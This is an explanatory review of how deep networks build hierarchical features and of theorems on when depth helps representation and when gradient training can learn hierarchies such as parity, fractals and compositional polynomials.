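*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, measured the average distance over which attention heads collect information. Some early heads worked across most of the image and others stayed local, and the average distance increased with depth. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found the same mixture in early layers and only global heads in the highest ones. But when they trained large transformers on ImageNet alone, without a much larger collection of images, the early layers didn't learn to work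 locally, and accuracy was much lower. With enough data, transformers can learn the local processing that convolutional networks have in their early layers by design.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found a similar order of features in four vision transformers trained in different ways. They used CLIP to label the units in each layer. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants became dominant later. In the first layer of one model, 19 units were labelled "green", whereas labels in late layers seldom appeared more than twice.

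The labels describe only the images that excite a unit most, and the researchers kept fewer than half of the units in each layer because the other labels were less reliable. Other methods give similar results. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* used optimised images and found fine dots and stripes in a vision transformer's first two layers and more complex patterns by the fifth. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found repetitive textures in early transformer layers and features for dogs' ears and odometers in later ones.

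Growing receptive fields are therefore not necessary for the order. But the architecture also limits each layer to a few steps of calculation, and detecting green takes fewer steps than detecting a dog, even for a layer that receives input from every pixel. This limit alone could keep the most complex features out of the first layer, but it can't explain why colour detectors become rare in the last one.

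### When layers can pass their input on unchanged

Transformers and ResNets also have residual connections, which add a layer's result to its input instead of replacing it. If h₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are the calculations in two layers, the output is

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

In a residual network, the second layer receives both the original input and the first layer's contribution. It can build on that contribution, or it can rely on the original input, in which case the two layers work in parallel even though one comes after the other. A deep residual network could therefore behave like a collection of shallow ones.

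Residual connections carry much of the information in vision transformers. Raghu and colleagues found that the representations in early and late layers were much more similar in these models than in ResNets. When they trained a transformer without the residual connections in one middle block, the layers before that block became dissimilar to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4%. A late layer's representation may therefore contain many early features along with what later layers add.

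Most of the direct evidence on whether residual layers build on each other comes from language models, which are also transformers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compare three possibilities in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. Layers might compose increasingly abstract features, refine one estimate along a smooth path, or make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. In the last case, if n layers make independent errors of equal size, the squared error of their average is 1/n of a single layer's.

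Liu and colleagues found that the part of a language model's error that depends on depth falls roughly in this way. Deeper models also made smaller changes at each middle layer, and successive changes had little in common, which counts against smooth refinement. They conclude that most layers act like an ensemble of similar estimators, though the first and last layers behave differently. Their evidence against composition is less direct. They expected that if layers composed features, simple inputs would stop changing early, and they found this for only 0.4% of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one model. But a model could compose features and still change every token at every layer.

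Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected the calculations in later layers, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less but still changed the next-word prediction. The early layers seem to build on each other, while the later ones mostly adjust the prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, similarly describe early layers guessing common words and later layers using the context to refine those guesses.

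If models combined intermediate answers, they should use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase for difficult mathematics or for questions that require several facts. When they tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-weight model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same calculation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers that models used effectively stayed stable, and that training for long written reasoning didn't significantly increase it.

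In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues found partial evidence that transformers use more layers for harder problems. They tested models on family puzzles with 2 to 10 steps, such as working out that the sister of Michael's son is Michael's daughter. The models had to answer in one token. In some of the larger models, correct answers to short puzzles began to emerge several layers earlier than answers to long ones. Models generally used more layers to combine information across the text as the puzzles got longer. Both effects were clearer after further training on the puzzles, especially when that training did not have to preserve the models' general language ability. Csordás and colleagues had also found that small models trained only on mathematics used more depth for later steps of a calculation.

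The same kind of architecture can therefore use its depth to different degrees, depending on its training. The results for language models show that stacking layers doesn't guarantee that each one builds on the last, though they don't show how image networks use their depth.

### A comparison with the visual cortex

The brain has a similar progression from simple to complex, and its cause is also unclear. In the images that Bladon and Bent optimised with the brain model TRIBE v2, the curves for V4 were two to three times as large as the edges for the primary visual cortex (V1). But the steps in between weren't always distinct. Some images for V1 and V2 looked alike, and TRIBE v2 predicted that the image optimised for V3 would produce a stronger response in V4 than in V3.

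Receptive fields in the cortex also grow along this pathway, so there too the progression from simple to complex could come from learning or from architecture. The fourfold advantage of the optimised faces over a real one comes from a comparison with a single photograph. All these responses are a model's predictions, and Bladon and Bent leave testing the images on people to future work.

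## Why is it not enough that deep networks can represent hierarchies?

Trained networks don't always use their layers to build on one another, which raises the question of what they gain when they do. The oldest mathematical answer is that a deep network can represent some functions, including many hierarchical ones, with far fewer units than a shallow network needs. But a proof of this kind shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and gradient descent fails to learn some hierarchies.

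### What one hidden layer can do

The universal approximation theorem states that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error ε, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. A hidden layer is a layer of units between the input and the output, and one example of a bounded region is the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

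*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) traces the result to 1989, when George Cybenko and two other groups proved versions of it for units whose output rises from 0 to 1. A 1993 theorem showed that units can use any continuous function except a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding any number of quadratics, for instance, only gives another quadratic.

Depth is therefore never necessary for approximating a continuous function, so any case for it has to be about efficiency. The theorem gives no limit on the number of units, and a simple construction shows how large that number can become. Suppose that a function of one variable between 0 and 1 never has a slope steeper than 1, and that ε is 0.1. Cutting the interval into 10 pieces and keeping the output constant on each is then enough, with one unit switching on at the start of each piece. The same approach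 takes a grid of about 100 cells for two variables, about 100 million for eight, and about 10¹⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ for the 155,000 numbers in an AlexNet input. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

Smoother functions can be approximated with fewer units. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, show that a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate a function of n variables to within ε, where the function's derivatives up to order m have a fixed bound. With n = 8 and ε = 0.1, this is 10⁸ if m = 1 but only 10 if m = 8. No method whose weights vary continuously with the function can improve on this rate for all functions of the given smoothness.

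The curse of dimensionality applies to a class of functions as a whole, so it may not apply to a smaller class within it. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a 1993 result by Andrew Barron for functions whose high-frequency components fade quickly enough. For these functions, a network with N units in one hidden layer can achieve a mean squared error of order 1/N, whatever the number of variables. An argument for depth therefore has to identify functions that deep networks can approximate with far fewer units than shallow ones need.

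### Folding a line ten times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a very simple example. It uses the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. On this interval, two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

For example, t(0.25) = 0.5 and t(0.75) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The map folds the interval in half, so that t gives x and 1 − x the same value, and stretches the result back to full length. Applying t again produces a complete rise and fall on each half of the interval, which makes four linear pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces using 20 ReLUs, two in each of ten layers.

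A network with one hidden layer can only add its units' outputs together. Each ReLU bends the graph at one point, and a graph with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep network needs fewer units because it reuses the same small module, with each layer applying it to everything the earlier layers have produced.

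The shallow network does badly even when an approximation is enough. Telgarsky placed evenly spaced points on the interval and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. With 1,024 points, the 20-ReLU network classifies every one correctly, while a function with p linear pieces misclassifies at least (1,024 − 4p)/3,072 of them. A network with 50 units in one hidden layer has at most 51 pieces, so it misclassifies at least 26% of the points.

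The comparison extends beyond one hidden layer. For any whole number k, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) constructs a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, but that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate well. The result also covers convolutional networks with max pooling. With k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while any network with 20 layers or fewer needs more than a million to approximate the function well. But the deep network also has 16,008 layers, compared with 50 in ResNet-50.

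These functions also oscillate very fast. After ten applications of the tent map, a change in x of less than 0.001 can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears if the size of a network is measured by a particular norm of its weights instead of its number of units. By that measure, a network that computes the function with 1,024 pieces has a size of at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, at any depth. The sawtooth function proves that depth can reduce the number of units needed, but it has little in common with a hierarchy of edges, parts and objects.

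### Functions made of two-input parts

Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, studied functions that are closer to such a hierarchy. Their main example has eight inputs and combines them in pairs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

With n inputs there are n − 1 parts, each with only two inputs. A deep network with the same tree structure can use a small group of units for each part, and each group needs on the order of ε^(−2/m) units. The total number of units is therefore proportional to n − 1, instead of having n in the exponent. The table ignores constant factors, which the theorems leave unspecified.

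| Network | Order of the number of units | n = 8, m = 1, ε = 0.1 | n = 16, m = 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | ε^(−n/m) | 100,000,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| Deep, with matching tree | (n − 1) ε^(−2/m) | 700 | 1,500 |

The component functions have to be smooth for this to work. If h₁ is slightly wrong, h₅ receives a slightly wrong input, and a limit on the slope of h₅ limits how much the error grows as it passes up the tree.

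The comparison is uneven because the shallow network needs its 10⁸ to handle every smooth function of eight variables, while the deep network's 700 covers only those that fit the tree. Some functions that fit the tree are also easy for shallow networks, such as the sum of the eight inputs, which two ReLUs can compute. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that a lower bound for compositional functions needs a separate proof, and they list particular functions for which such a proof exists, including Telgarsky's. The deep network's structure must also contain the function's tree, so the designer has to know roughly which inputs belong together.

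Convolutional networks have this kind of design because each unit takes its input from a small patch. Poggio and colleagues argue that this locality, more than the use of the same filter at every position, gives convolutional networks their advantage. To check this, they trained two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one with the same filters everywhere and the other with separate filters for each position. Both did much better than fully connected networks with two or five layers.

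### Almost every useful function is a hierarchy

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that a theory of deep learning has to include this kind of structure. They call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is composed of simpler functions, each with at most a small constant number of inputs, and the number of these functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d.

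They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property. The proof translates the computer program into a circuit of logic gates. A program that runs in polynomial time needs only polynomially many gates, and each gate has only a few inputs, so the circuit is the required composition. A deep network of polynomial size can therefore approximate any such function. If a computer can efficiently recognise a dog in a photograph, a reasonably small deep network can represent that computation.

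The theorem is too general to explain which functions networks learn. It covers even cryptographic functions, whose outputs look random to any efficient learner. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, describing compositional sparsity as necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

A 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably invert. If they exist, no polynomial-time algorithm, including gradient descent, can learn every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes.

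Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Many other hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. The running time in that title grows more slowly than any exponential, but it could still grow much faster than any polynomial. The refutation rules out one-way functions that take time exponential in the size of the circuit that computes them to invert. The 1986 result needs only that inversion takes more than polynomial time, so its assumption is still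 unproved but has not been refuted.

The 1986 result is also about the worst case. It shows that some compositionally sparse functions are unlearnable, but not that image recognition is one of them. Danhofer and colleagues point out that learning becomes feasible with training data for each simple function in the composition, provided each one is learnable. Daniely's theorem relies on similar help.

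### Parity and the missing signal

Parity is a hierarchy that is easy to represent but that gradient descent can barely detect. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label depends on a hidden subset of the positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

The label can be computed by combining the chosen bits in pairs with the operation XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two ReLUs are enough for each XOR:

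a XOR b = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

If the subset contains 30 bits, a tree of 29 XORs, built from 58 ReLUs, computes the label. One hidden layer can do it with 30, because the label alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of ones rises. So a network that fails to learn parity isn't failing because it is too small or too shallow.

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it, because the gradient may barely depend on which function is being learned. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that for a family of targets such as the parities, the gradient at any given setting of the weights is almost certain to be nearly the same whichever target produced the labels. This holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

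A calculation with squared error shows why. Write the bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that the label for a subset S is the product of the bits in S. The target affects the slope of the loss for a given weight only through

c(S) = the average over inputs x of label(x) × g(x)

where g(x) is how much the network's output changes when that weight changes. Any two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. As a result, the squares of c(S) for all 2ⁿ possible subsets add up to the average of g(x)². If that average is 1 and n is 30, about a billion subsets share a total of 1, and a typical c(S) is about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003. The rest of the slope is identical for every target. The random error in an average over N examples shrinks only as 1/√N, so detecting a signal this small takes around 2³⁰ examples, which is as many as there are possible inputs.

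This argument needs no unproved assumption about computation, so a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis wouldn't affect it. It does assume random inputs, a randomly chosen target, and a learner that receives only averaged gradients with limited precision. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 proof therefore doesn't establish that stochastic gradient descent fails, because gradients from individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), a carefully chosen starting network would probably let gradient descent learn parities.

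A different algorithm solves the problem easily, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and slightly more than n of them are usually enough to identify the subset. Parity is therefore hard for ordinary gradient training in particular. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes experiments in which a standard network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

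### Coarse and fine detail

With parity, even getting most of the hierarchy right does not help predict the label. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies hierarchies where getting part of it right can help, and varies how much it helps. It uses fractals, shapes that repeat the same structure at smaller and smaller scales.

Their simplest case is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples come from the pieces that remain and negative examples from the gaps, in equal numbers. A deep network can represent the set by folding, much as it does with the sawtooth. Each fold places the two outer thirds on top of each other, so the same calculation can handle both. About 2n layers of 10 units are enough, whereas a single hidden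 layer needs exponentially many units.

The accuracy a shallower network can reach depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. Suppose there are five rounds and the negative examples are spread evenly over them. A network that recognises only the gaps from the first three misses two fifths of the negative examples, so its overall error is 20%. If all the negative examples are in the narrow gaps from the fifth round, the same network has an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

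Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that with enough rounds, training deep networks also fails on the second arrangement. The network starts with random weights, so its graph bends at random places. The pieces that remain after ten rounds cover only 1.7% of the interval, and after more rounds there is probably no bend inside any of them, so the network is linear on each piece. Just before the last round, each piece has positive examples in its outer thirds and negative ones in its middle third. Both groups have the same average position, so a linear function gives them the same average output. Any change to a weight therefore improves the fit to one group exactly as much as it worsens the fit to the other, and the gradient is zero.

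The gradient can be larger if some of the negative examples lie in the coarser gaps from earlier rounds. If a share q of them does, the theorem limits the gradient for every weight at the start of training to 2.5q, so a small q leaves little to guide the first step.

This proof doesn't depend on a conjecture about computation either, but it assumes a particular random initialisation, the hinge loss and a gradient averaged over all possible examples. Noise would make stochastic gradient descent drift away from the starting point, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that it would be very unlikely to reach a good solution, since the loss is flat almost everywhere.

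The theorem also requires a very deep fractal. For a network with five layers of 100 units and a 99% chance of failure, the formula gives 43 rounds. The last gaps are about 3 × 10⁻²¹ wide, too narrow for double-precision arithmetic to resolve over most of the interval.

In more realistic experiments, they trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional version of the Cantor set built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly, a wide enough five-layer network had almost no error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell drastically as the negative examples moved into the finer gaps. The same happened with two other fractals, but not with the Sierpinski triangle when the network was wide enough, possibly because five rounds produce too few separate regions to make the problem hard.

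Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient training of a deep network fails whenever shallow networks can barely beat guessing. They have proved this only for Cantor sets. The converse is false, because a network with one hidden layer can represent a parity function that training usually doesn't find. A good shallow approximation may therefore be necessary for training to succeed, but it isn't sufficient.

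### Lower parts have to show in the labels

Parity and the fine Cantor set have the same defect, which is that a learner with only part of the hierarchy can't tell from the labels that the part is useful. Compare two functions of four random bits that have the same tree structure:

(x₁ XOR x₂) XOR (x₃ XOR x₄)

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

In the first function, the label is 1 half of the time whatever the value of x₁ XOR x₂, so a unit that computes x₁ XOR x₂ does not reduce the error until another unit computes x₃ XOR x₄ and a third combines them. In the second, the label is always 1 when x₁ AND x₂ is true, and is 1 only a quarter of the time when it is false. A unit that computes x₁ AND x₂ therefore reduces the error immediately, even if the rest of the network is still random. Both functions are equally easy to represent, and with only four bits both are easy to learn, but larger parity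 trees become hard to learn because computing one part does not reduce the error on its own.

In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between representing a function and learning it from a feasible number of examples. In their setting, recovering the intermediate features first turns one hard problem into several easier ones. Recovering those features without labels for them is possible only if the final labels contain some information about them.

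Ren and colleagues present a set of conditions as sufficient for learning a hierarchy one layer at a time, the first being that the output correlates with the lower-level parts. They don't claim that these conditions are necessary. Special algorithms can learn without the correlation, as when parity is learned by solving linear equations, and so can learners given labels for the intermediate steps. But the failures of ordinary gradient training on final labels alone suggest that it can learn a hierarchy only if the lower parts are detectable before the upper parts are known. For example, a fur detector would have to improve the network's guesses about which photographs show a Samoyed before any later unit could combine fur with ears and a snout.

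## What has been proved about feature learning in networks of two or three layers?

The first general guarantees for gradient training covered very wide networks whose weights barely move, so each unit responds to much the same patterns after training as before. These guarantees therefore don't explain how features are learned. Later theorems cover networks of two or three layers whose units do change, and give conditions under which training finds hidden structure in the target.

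### The lazy regime

When weights barely move, a straight-line approximation describes the network well. Let f₀(x) be the output at the starting weights, Δᵢ the change in weight i, and φᵢ(x) the slope of the output with respect to that weight at the start. Then

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Δ₁φ₁(x) + Δ₂φ₂(x) + …

Suppose a tiny network computes a × w × x, with both weights, a and w, starting at 1. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is then x. If each weight rises by 0.01, the output is 1.0201x, and the linear approximation based on these slopes gives 1.02x. If each weight instead rises by 1, the output is 4x, but the approximation gives only 3x.

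During training only the Δs change, and the functions φ stay fixed. Training is therefore linear regression with the φs as its inputs. A learner of this type, which fits a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, is a kernel method. Its kernel measures how similarly the features respond to two inputs:

K(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

A gradient step that raises a network's output for x′ also changes its output for x, in proportion to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′).

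Every local minimum of the squared error in linear regression is a global minimum, so gradient descent with small steps converges to the lowest error. This made the lazy regime, where networks are linearised, the easiest setting in which to prove that training works. Simon and colleagues also report that the theory accurately predicts how well linearised networks perform on new data.

The lazy regime can't explain how networks learn to detect edges or parts. During training, a hidden unit's response to a photograph stays almost exactly what the random starting weights made it, so a layer that starts without edge detectors never develops them. The regime may still describe some real training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear, but fine-tuning starts from features that earlier training produced.

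Learning with fixed features can also take far more data than necessary. According to *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026), NTK regression needs at least on the order of 4ᴸ examples to learn the depth-L version of Telgarsky's sawtooth, which is about a million when L = 10. The minimum number of examples that any method would need grows only polynomially with L, though this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a real network could learn from that few. The paper found no such gap between NTK regression and the minimum on smooth targets, so a kernel method is sometimes good enough.

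### When the features move

Whether a wide network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled. If a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units divides the sum of the units' contributions by the square root of the width, 100, the slope of the output with respect to each output weight is about 0.01. Moving every output weight by 0.01 in the helpful direction then changes the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, so tiny movements are enough to fit the data.

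If the network divides by the width itself, each slope is about 0.0001, and the weights have to move by about 1 to have the same effect. The units must therefore change substantially, and they can specialise. Simon and colleagues call this the rich regime. For networks with one hidden layer, it is also called the mean-field regime, because the theory describes the distribution of all the units rather than each one individually.

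The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units learns a target made of three such units. With a small multiplier on the output (0.1), the network's weights grew and clustered around the directions of the target's three units. With a large multiplier (30), the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, so a falling loss does not show that a network is learning features.

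### A staircase of variables

Once features can move, the form of the target decides how easily training finds them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of d random inputs, each +1 or −1:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

x₁x₂x₃

Both functions depend on the same three inputs, which aren't known in advance. Any method with fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either function, because its features must cover every possible trio. A two-layer network in the mean-field regime can learn the longer function from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn the product alone from that many. With d = 100 and constants ignored, the network needs 100 examples to learn the longer function, while a fixed-feature method needs at least a million.

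The reason lies in what pushes each weight at the start of training. Write y for the label. The push on a unit's weight w₂, which multiplies x₂, includes the terms

c₁ × average(y x₂) + c₂ × w₁ × average(y x₁x₂)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the unit's nonlinear function. For the longer function, y has an average product of 1 with x₁, so w₁ starts to grow at once. Its average product with x₂ is 0, but with x₁x₂ it is 1, so w₂ begins to grow when w₁ has. The push on w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, and it becomes noticeable last. Each term of the function reveals the next variable.

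Learning the product x₁x₂x₃ alone is a three-variable version of the parity problem. Every average is 0 unless it includes all three inputs, so the push on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two weights. If d = 10,000 and the weights start at about 0.01, the push is about 0.0001, while the random error in an average over 10,000 examples is about 0.01.

The general condition, the merged-staircase property, is that the terms can be put in an order where each one adds at most one new variable. The functions x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ have the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because its last term adds two new variables. Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning with on the order of d examples in their setting, and that it is sufficient except for certain functions, including some symmetric ones on which training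 gets stuck. They did not prove that functions without the property cannot be learned from more data.

The result makes precise how a simple part of a target can lead training to a more complicated part. But these steps happen one after another in the weights of a single hidden layer, so no layer builds on the features of another.

### Learning g(p(x)) with three layers

A third layer allows a feature that is itself a nonlinear function of the input. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studied targets of the form g(p(x)). The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, p is a polynomial of degree k that turns them into a single number, and g is a polynomial of degree q in that number. One example with d = 100 is

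p = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀)/√50

g(p) = p + p² − 1

The whole function has degree kq, and a kernel method needs on the order of d^(kq) examples to learn it because it can't use the composition. Wang and colleagues proved that a three-layer network needs only about dᵏ, roughly as many as it would need to learn p from labels that gave p's value directly. For k = q = 2 and d = 100, the whole function has degree 4, and the network needs 10⁴ examples where the kernel method needs 10⁸, constants aside. The constants matter at this size, because a general quadratic in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients and a general quartic has about 4.6 million, a ratio of roughly 900 rather than 10,000.

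The network has a bottleneck. Its lower part computes one number from the input, and its upper part computes the output from that number. Training has two stages, each with its own data:

1. The first-layer weights stay at their random values. Gradient descent trains only the weights that combine the first-layer units into the bottleneck number, which it fits directly to the labels.
2. Gradient descent then trains only the output weights of the upper part, which learn g as a curve in one variable.

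It may seem impossible to learn p in the first stage, when g is still unknown and the labels never show p by itself. It works because the lower part can only represent polynomials of degree k, so it learns the best approximation of that degree to the labels. In the example, that means the best quadratic approximation to p + p² − 1. The term p is already quadratic. Almost all of p² − 1 consists of degree-4 terms such as x₁x₂x₃x₄, which are uncorrelated with every quadratic. What remains is

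(1/50) × [(x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1) + … + (x₁₀₀² − 1)]

This remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with 1 for p. With 10,000 inputs it would be about 0.03. The best quadratic approximation is therefore p plus an error that shrinks as d grows.

Wang and colleagues prove the same for general k. The best degree-k approximation to g(p(x)) is close to p times the average slope of g. Their proof requires p to be a balanced sum of many independent terms, so that its values are nearly Gaussian.

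Each stage is a kernel regression, but the whole procedure isn't a kernel method, because the second stage uses a feature that the first stage learned from the labels. Taking repeated gradient steps also matters. An earlier algorithm took a single large gradient step in its first stage and needed about d⁴ examples for quadratic p, which is no better than a kernel method when g is also quadratic.

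To see whether the result depends on training in stages, Wang and colleagues also trained all the weights together, with cubic p and g and between 16 and 40 inputs. The network needed roughly d³ examples, or 64,000 for 40 inputs, and its bottleneck number became almost perfectly correlated with p. By comparison, the full target has degree 9, and 40⁹ is more than 10¹⁴. But the first-layer units computed cubes, which suited a cubic p. The theorem similarly assumes that the units' nonlinear function is a polynomial of the right degree k, so the designer has to know how complex the hidden feature is before training starts.

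A later paper, *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024), extends the analysis to targets with several hidden features.

### The information exponent

The argument fails if g has an average slope of zero. For example, with g(p) = p² − 1, the best quadratic approximation would contain only the small remainder, so the first stage wouldn't find p.

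The information exponent measures this using the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. Those of degree 1, 2 and 3 are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree, starting from 1, of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with g. For example, z + z² − 1 has exponent 1, z² − 1 has exponent 2, and z³ − 3z has exponent 3. The cube z³ has exponent 1, because it correlates with z.

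A higher exponent means a weaker signal at the start. Suppose a unit has to find one hidden direction among d inputs. A random starting direction overlaps with it by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. With exponent s, the push towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power s − 1. For d = 10,000, the push is of order 1 when s = 1, 0.01 when s = 2 and 0.0001 when s = 3. The same difficulty arose with x₁x₂x₃, where a push also depended on the product of two small weights.

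Wang and colleagues assume exponent 1 for g, and so does *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026), which studies another hierarchical target. A composition has more than one stage, however, and each stage can hide the one below it. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, therefore set an exponent for each. Their main target has the form

f(x) = g(h), h = [P(z₁) + P(z₂) + …]/√r

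The r = d^ε variables zᵢ, with ε between 0 and 1, are hidden weighted sums of the d inputs, and P is a polynomial of degree k. Dandi and colleagues require g to have exponent 1, so that the labels correlate with h, and P to have exponent 2. The labels then also correlate with the squares of the zᵢ, which pushes the first-layer units towards the hidden sums. The condition fails when the label is the sign of h₁h₂h₃, the product of three such features. They believe that reusing the same data for several steps would allow a much weaker condition, but they haven't proved it.

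### What is proved for greater depth

The first layer stays random in the network of Wang and colleagues, but Dandi and colleagues prove a result for a network in which it learns too. The first layer recovers the hidden sums from about d^(1+ε) examples, the second recovers h from about d^(kε), and the last needs very few more to fit g. Each layer reduces the number of variables the next one must handle, from d to d^ε to 1.

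The running example uses ε = ½, k = 3 and g = tanh, an S-shaped curve. The table gives approximate numbers of training examples for d = 100, when there are 10 hidden sums.

| Learner | 1,000 examples (d^1.5) | 10,000 examples (d²) | 1,000,000 examples (d³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | No better than guessing | Quadratic part of the target | Cubic part as well |
| Two-layer network | Cubic approximation in the hidden sums | Little further gain | Terms up to degree 6 in the hidden sums |
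| Three-layer network | Whole target | Whole target | Whole target |

The limit on kernel methods is proved, but for the two-layer network Dandi and colleagues give only a heuristic argument and simulations. In the simulations, a three-layer network had a lower error than the best they calculated for a two-layer one, and it did about equally well when ordinary backpropagation trained all the layers together. The proof for the three-layer network needs a more artificial procedure, which trains the first layer on fresh batches, resets the second layer and gives it one large, specially rescaled gradient step, then fits the output weights by regression.

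For deeper targets they prove much less. Their second theorem allows any number of levels, but it assumes that the earlier layers have already recovered the features just below the top without error. Under that assumption, they prove only that one gradient step recovers the single feature at the top.

They expect the complete process to work level by level. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden sums and 10 intermediate features, with quadratic functions between the levels. By their count, learning the sums would take about a million examples, the intermediate features about 100,000 and the top feature about 100. A proof would have to show that a layer can recover many nonlinear features at once, and that its errors don't spoil what the layers above learn. They prove neither.

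### A spectral method in place of gradient descent

Gradient descent is difficult to analyse even with three layers, so in February 2026 Tabanelli and colleagues replaced it with a sequence of explicit calculations. Their targets are also harder at the bottom level, because the d^ε features are polynomials of degree k in the inputs, whereas those of Dandi and colleagues were weighted sums. A quadratic function combines these features into one number, and g turns that number into the label.

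The method looks for directions in which the label depends on the square of a feature. With two Gaussian inputs and y = u₁² − 1, for example, averaging y times each product of inputs gives the matrix

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 0 |

The matrix's only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along u₁, the input that matters. For quadratic features of 100 inputs, the method replaces the inputs with all 5,050 products of two inputs, including squares, and then forms the corresponding 5,050 × 5,050 matrix. If there are ten hidden features, ten eigenvalues should stand out from the noise. The method computes the corresponding features, applies the same procedure to them to find the next level, and finally fits a curve in one variable.

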